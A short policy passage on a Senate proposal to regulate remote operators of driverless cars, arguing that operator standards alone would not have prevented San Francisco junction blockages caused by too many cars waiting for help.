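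On 31 March 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey's office announced that he had asked NHTSA to investigate and was working on a bill. It would set standards for where remote operators work, what qualifications they need, how quickly their connection responds and what companies must report. Such rules might reduce wrong answers and would show how often cars need help. They would not by themselves have cleared the junctions in San Francisco, where qualified people with a working connection had too many cars to answer. To prevent such blockages, a regulator would have to limit how long a car may wait in traffic and make companies test their teams with requests from hundreds of cars at once.
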